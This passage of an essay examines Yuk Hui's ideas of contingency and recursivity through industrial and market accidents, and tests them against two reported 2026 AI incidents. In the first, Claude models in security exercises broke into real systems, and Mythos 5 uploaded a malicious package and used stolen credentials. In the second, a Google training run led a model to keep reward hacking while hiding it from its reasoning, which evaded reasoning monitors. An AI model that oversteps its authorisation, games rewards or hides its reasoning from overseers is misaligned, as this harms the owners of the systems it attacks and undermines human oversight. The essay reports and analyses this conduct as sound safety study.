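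Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. Much the same happened at Knight, where people also made things worse by acting reasonably on a mistaken understanding of the problem. Algorithmic catastrophes therefore look more like Perrow's kind of accident in faster systems than like a new kind.

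The Knight case also counts against the other half of Hui's claim, because investigators traced its causes in detail. The Commission found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and that nobody acted on the 97 emails mentioning an error that the firm's systems sent to staff before the market opened. It fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

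In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on the blog Kitchen Soap, the engineer John Allspaw criticises this way of explaining the accident. He draws on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argued that investigators often reconstruct events using facts they learned later, which makes the crucial mistake look obvious. To the people at work that morning, the installation seemed finished, and the emails were not set up as alarms. On this view, saying what they failed to do does not explain why they acted as they did.

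Allspaw is right about explanation, but the Commission had to decide whether Knight had met its legal duty to control its access to the market, which meant comparing what the firm did with what it should have done. A rule that a second person checks every installation might also prevent another such accident, even if it does little to explain the first technician's state of mind.

Still, his criticism shows that an accident is much easier to trace than to foresee, whether the system consists of valves or software. This is especially true when separate programs interact. In the flash crash, the selling program and the high-frequency traders' programs could each follow their own rules while the market failed, and engineers testing one program alone would probably have missed the danger. The conflict between copies of Amazon's address program in October 2025 was similar, and Amazon could reconstruct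 it afterwards and plan a repair, as the makers of the Comet had done. Hui has good grounds for saying that such failures are hard to anticipate, but much weaker grounds for saying that nobody can trace or avoid them.

### Meillassoux and absolute contingency

Hui ends the essay with a kind of contingency that nobody could prepare for, even in principle. He takes it from the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who argued in *After Finitude* (2006) that the laws of nature hold for no reason and could change for no reason at any moment. For Meillassoux, the only necessary truth about existing things is that they are contingent.

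Meillassoux reaches this conclusion through a dispute among philosophers. Many since Kant have held that people can know the world only as it appears to thought. Idealists go further and say that nothing exists apart from thought. Anyone who wants to resist idealism has to allow that things might really be otherwise than thought takes them to be. If this possibility were itself only an appearance, the idealist would win. Meillassoux therefore argues that his opponents already accept one absolute truth, that whatever exists could be otherwise.

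Meillassoux rejects the objection that if the laws of nature could change, they would surely have changed by now. He says it treats the world like a die that keeps landing on the same face. A gambler who suspects that a die is loaded can calculate how unlikely such a run is, because he knows the die has six faces. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that for every set there is a larger one, and Meillassoux infers that there is no total set of possible worlds. Without a total, he says, nobody can calculate how improbable it is that the laws have stayed the same.

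According to the abstract, the essay uses this "absolutization of contingency" to suggest a way of understanding the "speculative aesthetics" of algorithmic catastrophes. The idea seems to help Hui think about events that lie beyond anything a designer has allowed for. But absolute contingency applies to everything equally, so it cannot explain why automated systems in particular produce catastrophes. If the laws of nature could change without reason, an abacus would be as exposed as a stock exchange. None of the market crashes Hui discusses required such a change. Hui came to have doubts about Meillassoux, telling Lovink in 2019 that the new foundation Meillassoux claimed to have developed was "far from being satisfactory", but he still wanted to find a positive use for absolute contingency.

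## Recursivity and what it implies for AI failures

In the 2015 essay, chance comes back to harm the systems that people built against it. Hui gives chance a more constructive role in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), as something that some machines need.

Recursivity is a looping process in which a system returns to itself and changes in response to what has happened. Hui told Lovink that it is like a spiral, because it deviates from itself on each round. He traces the idea to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant used the term "reflective judgment" for starting from a particular case and looking for a rule, as a naturalist does with an unfamiliar plant, rather than applying a known rule, as a judge does with a statute. Hui regards this as a forerunner of feedback, and follows it through the German philosophers Schelling and Hegel to Wiener's cybernetics.

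### Machines that need chance

Hui contrasts recursive machines with linear ones, in which each part simply drives the next. In an interview summarized in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he says that a clock stops when one gear is missing, but a spider that loses two legs regains its balance and keeps walking. He thinks machines with feedback have become more like the spider. An unexpected event may wreck a linear machine, while a recursive one uses such events to develop. Hui says machine learning can absorb them much as an organism does.

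Suppose, to use an example that is not Hui's, that a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a number *w*, which starts at 2 pounds per mile. A one-mile trip then costs 3 pounds, so the program adds half of its 1-pound error to *w* and will predict 2.50 pounds for the next one-mile trip. If every fare had matched its prediction, *w* would never have changed and the program would have learned nothing. In this sense the recursive mode "demands constant contingencies", a phrase Díaz Alva quotes from the book.

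Hui also writes that learning algorithms "domesticate" contingency by reducing it to the most probable. The 3-pound fare was a surprise, but after enough similar trips the program will predict it.

This goes beyond the relative contingency of the essay. Unlike a fuse, which learns nothing from melting, a learning system can work out much of what its designer did not specify. Hui's idea of contingency has also shifted. The book defines the contingent as the least probable or even the improbable, which is narrower than what could have been otherwise. For example, a fair coin that lands on heads could have landed on tails, but heads was not improbable.

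Hui also uses the word "recursivity" for more than one thing. His programming example for Lovink was the function f(x) = f(x − 1) + *a*. If f(0) is 2 and *a* is 3, then f(4) is always 14, and nothing unexpected can enter the calculation. He also cites Kurt Gödel's recursive functions, but these include everything a computer can calculate, even the movements of a clock. Neither example distinguishes the spider from the clock. That contrast depends on feedback from outside, and Hui told Lovink that he uses "recursivity" as a general name for feedback.

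If such machines learn from disturbances, it is not obvious why catastrophes would return. Hui's answer in 2019 was mostly political. He told Lovink that philosophy has to resist a totalizing tendency in organic thinking, which he saw in projects from social credit systems to "superintelligence". This is a reason to oppose a system that absorbs everything, but it does not explain why the system would break down.

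### What a feedback loop cannot absorb

A simple controller, again not Hui's example, suggests a more technical answer. Imagine a device that keeps a room at a target temperature. In each round it measures the error *e*, the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, and removes a fraction *k* of it. The next error is

e′ = e − ke = (1 − k)e.

With *k* = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5, then 2.5. An error caused by an open window shrinks the same way, which is the kind of absorption Hui has in mind. But with *k* = 2.5, the device overcorrects, so the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5. The loop is stable only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. Outside that range, it makes every disturbance larger, even though it measures each one perfectly.

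Now suppose that *k* is 0.5 again but the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. The device responds to *e* + 3, so

e′ = e − k(e + 3).

The error starts at 10, falls to 3.5, then 0.25, then −1.375, and settles at −3. The room is now 3 degrees too cold, but the thermometer shows the target temperature, so the device makes no further correction.

Learning would not necessarily help. If the device tried different values of *k* and kept whichever brought the reading to the target fastest, it would choose *k* = 1, which takes the room to 3 degrees below the target in one round. To discover the fault, it would need a second thermometer or a complaint from someone in the room.

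A system that acts on its predictions can also prevent evidence of its errors from appearing. *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, a favourable review by Erkan (2020), explains that Hui uses the term "preemption" for the delegation of decisions to algorithms. For example, a bank whose program refuses loans to people it expects to default never finds out which of them would have repaid. If the program is too harsh on some group, its refusals prevent the bank from getting the evidence it would need to correct the program.

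Disturbance can lead to disaster in a system that learns, because the system learns only from what it measures and may overreact or underreact to it. This is compatible with what Hui says about recursivity, but it makes his contrast with linear machines less sharp, because feedback protects a machine against some kinds of chance and exposes it to others.

Díaz Alva criticizes the book on different grounds. He distinguishes three meanings of contingency in computing: malfunction, unpredictability, and the production of something new. He places Hui with the second, and objects that Hui treats contingency as something that reaches computation from lived experience, which technology can then hamper or encourage. Díaz Alva is interested in the third, and thinks a program can produce something new even when it works exactly as it should.

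Hui could reply that whether an event is improbable depends partly on the system that predicts it. A fare of 3 pounds was unexpected in the taxi program only because *w* was 2. A recursive system also changes the world it measures next, so the line between inside and outside is not very firm. When *k* is 2.5, the open window causes the first error, and the controller makes all the later ones grow. This answers the charge that everything unexpected comes from outside. But the later errors lack the novelty Díaz Alva wants, because anyone who knows *k* and the first error can calculate them.

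### Two failures in 2026

Anthropic and Google both described AI failures in the autumn of 2026 that can be used to test Hui's account. This report, not Hui, applies his concepts to them.

In September the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

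A model in such an exercise works in a loop, in which it reads the record so far, writes some reasoning and takes an action, and the result is added to the record for the next round. Mythos 5 therefore saw plenty of evidence that the internet was real, but it kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same results one at a time, without the earlier record, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

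This looks like the faulty thermometer, with the earlier record pushing each new reading in the same direction. It also fits Hui's remark about reducing the contingent to the most probable. Security exercises don't usually have an open internet connection, and the model interpreted signs of one as features of an ordinary exercise.

But Mythos 5 did not behave like a controller that reaches its target once its thermometer is repaired. Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then re-ran the model from chosen points in the record. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, yet its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the problem was recklessness as well as biased reasoning. Better information helped far more with another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had correctly recognized its target as a real company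 but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes a test but does not work otherwise.

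The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They describe a small training run that was not part of any production model. As training went on, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

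Here the feedback loop made the measurement less reliable. The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could reduce it by writing something different while taking the same shortcuts. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but it isn't evidence that the penalty made the model hack more.

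Researchers can explain this result without Hui, using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. His essay does draw attention to how a means of control made the behaviour harder to control. However, neither case is a catastrophe on the scale of a market crash, and Google's run was never part of a product.

### Chance or disposition

Both cases involved an accident in the ordinary sense: a wrong network setting in Anthropic's exercises and a misdirected penalty at Google. But chance explains only part of what followed. When Anthropic simulated an exercise with a similar misconfiguration, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent.

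Aristotle would not call something an accident if it happens four times out of five. It is closer to a disposition, like the solubility of sugar. The coincidence was that a model disposed to keep going had an open connection. The silent hacking in Google's run was even less accidental, since training pushed the model towards it round after round.

Hui's two main concepts do little to describe dispositions of this kind. Contingency describes what reaches a system unexpectedly, and recursivity describes how the system takes it in. Neither describes what the system has learned to pursue, which matters a great deal when a model continues its task despite the evidence. To prevent the next incident, an engineer needs to know which training rewards encouraged this behavior.

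The concepts can also hide developers' choices. The instructions in Anthropic's exercises did not specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards of the released versions, which is normal for such tests. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Describing the incidents only as the revenge of contingency would leave out the people who could have checked the connection.

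Both companies worked out much of what had happened, which counts against Hui's claim that algorithmic catastrophes are harder to trace than industrial accidents. Anthropic's method resembled the tests on the Comet's fuselage. It was better in one respect, because Anthropic could return to the same moment many times and change one piece of evidence at a time.

The diagnosis was difficult, though. In July, Anthropic had said that the first three incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident. A second search covered about 481 million records, and a first scan of these picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Even then, Anthropic found no single root cause in the training. Google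 could detect silent hacking only because it could recognize hacks from the solutions themselves.

Only part of Hui's claim holds, namely that tracing such failures takes evidence from outside the loop that failed. Two published diagnoses also can't show how often diagnosis succeeds, since companies can't report failures they never noticed.

The evidence on prevention supports Hui somewhat more. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since added such exercises, and its newer models reason in a less biased way. But those models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the new tests, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems.

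### Hui on judgement and AI

Hui wrote about language models in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023). He rejects both the fear that machines will end the world and the view that they are merely mechanical. He associates the second view with the American philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man seems to understand Chinese but does not, and Searle thought the same was true of computers. Hui objects that this describes an eighteenth-century machine and ignores the recursive calculation of modern ones.

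The objection does not really defeat Searle's argument. The man in the room could also follow rules for recording his mistakes and revising the other rules, and he still would not know what the Chinese characters meant. Hui may be right that machines have some other kind of understanding, but he needs more than recursion to show it.

Hui is more persuasive about what learning depends on. He writes that a learning machine can improve its decisions by identifying and interpreting noise and failure, but still needs humans, often badly paid workers in developing countries, to tell it which decisions were right. Developers now also train models with automatic checks, such as software tests, so a person need not approve every answer. But people still have to choose the checks, and Google's stray penalty shows how a bad choice can teach a model the wrong thing.

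In his 2023 essay, Hui leaves open whether machines might one day judge. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had argued that AI can reckon, or calculate, but cannot judge, and Hui replied that it was hard to say how much longer this distinction could hold. By 2026 he had taken a firmer position. In *Kant Machine*, he asks what deserves to be called an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral, and whether an algorithm for perpetual peace exists. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine could imitate human conversation, but imitation is not enough to pass Hui's proposed "Kant test" of whether a machine can be moral. In Kant's ethics, a moral agent gives itself laws on the basis of reason, and Hui holds that a machine cannot do this because it always follows rules that someone else has imposed.

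According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui concludes that we cannot outsource judgement to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. He also thinks alignment, the effort to make AI follow human norms, starts from the wrong question, because norms differ between cultures and even within one country.

"Cannot" is ambiguous here. Armies and companies can let machines make decisions, so Hui must mean either that the result is not real judgement or that people remain responsible for it. The second claim is easier to defend and does not depend on what machines are. His premise that machines only follow rules imposed by others also fits poorly with his own account of recursive machines. Nobody at Google imposed a rule to take shortcuts silently, and the penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts. Hui could answer that a habit picked up in training is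 not a law the model gave itself through reason. That would preserve his point about moral autonomy, but he would have to give up the premise about imposed rules.

His dismissal of alignment is also too quick. Norms differ on many questions, but Anthropic, its testing partner and the owners of the attacked systems would all have agreed that the models should not break into those systems. The models failed to follow this shared norm, and preventing such failures is a large part of alignment research.

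Roome's *Book Review* (2026) of *Kant Machine* praises Hui's analysis of the limits of computation and agrees that alignment cannot replace autonomous moral judgement. But Roome, writing from the perspective of practical theology, finds Hui's picture of moral life formal and solitary because it places that life almost entirely inside one rational mind. He thinks people learn moral judgement slowly, among others and under the pressure of real situations. The immediate danger, in his view, is that overburdened people will leave difficult moral decisions to a fluent system.

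Something similar can happen to an automated overseer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the records and permission to question Anthropic's staff. That arrangement is closer to Roome's idea of judgement than to Hui's, since it relies on people who can check one another's conclusions.
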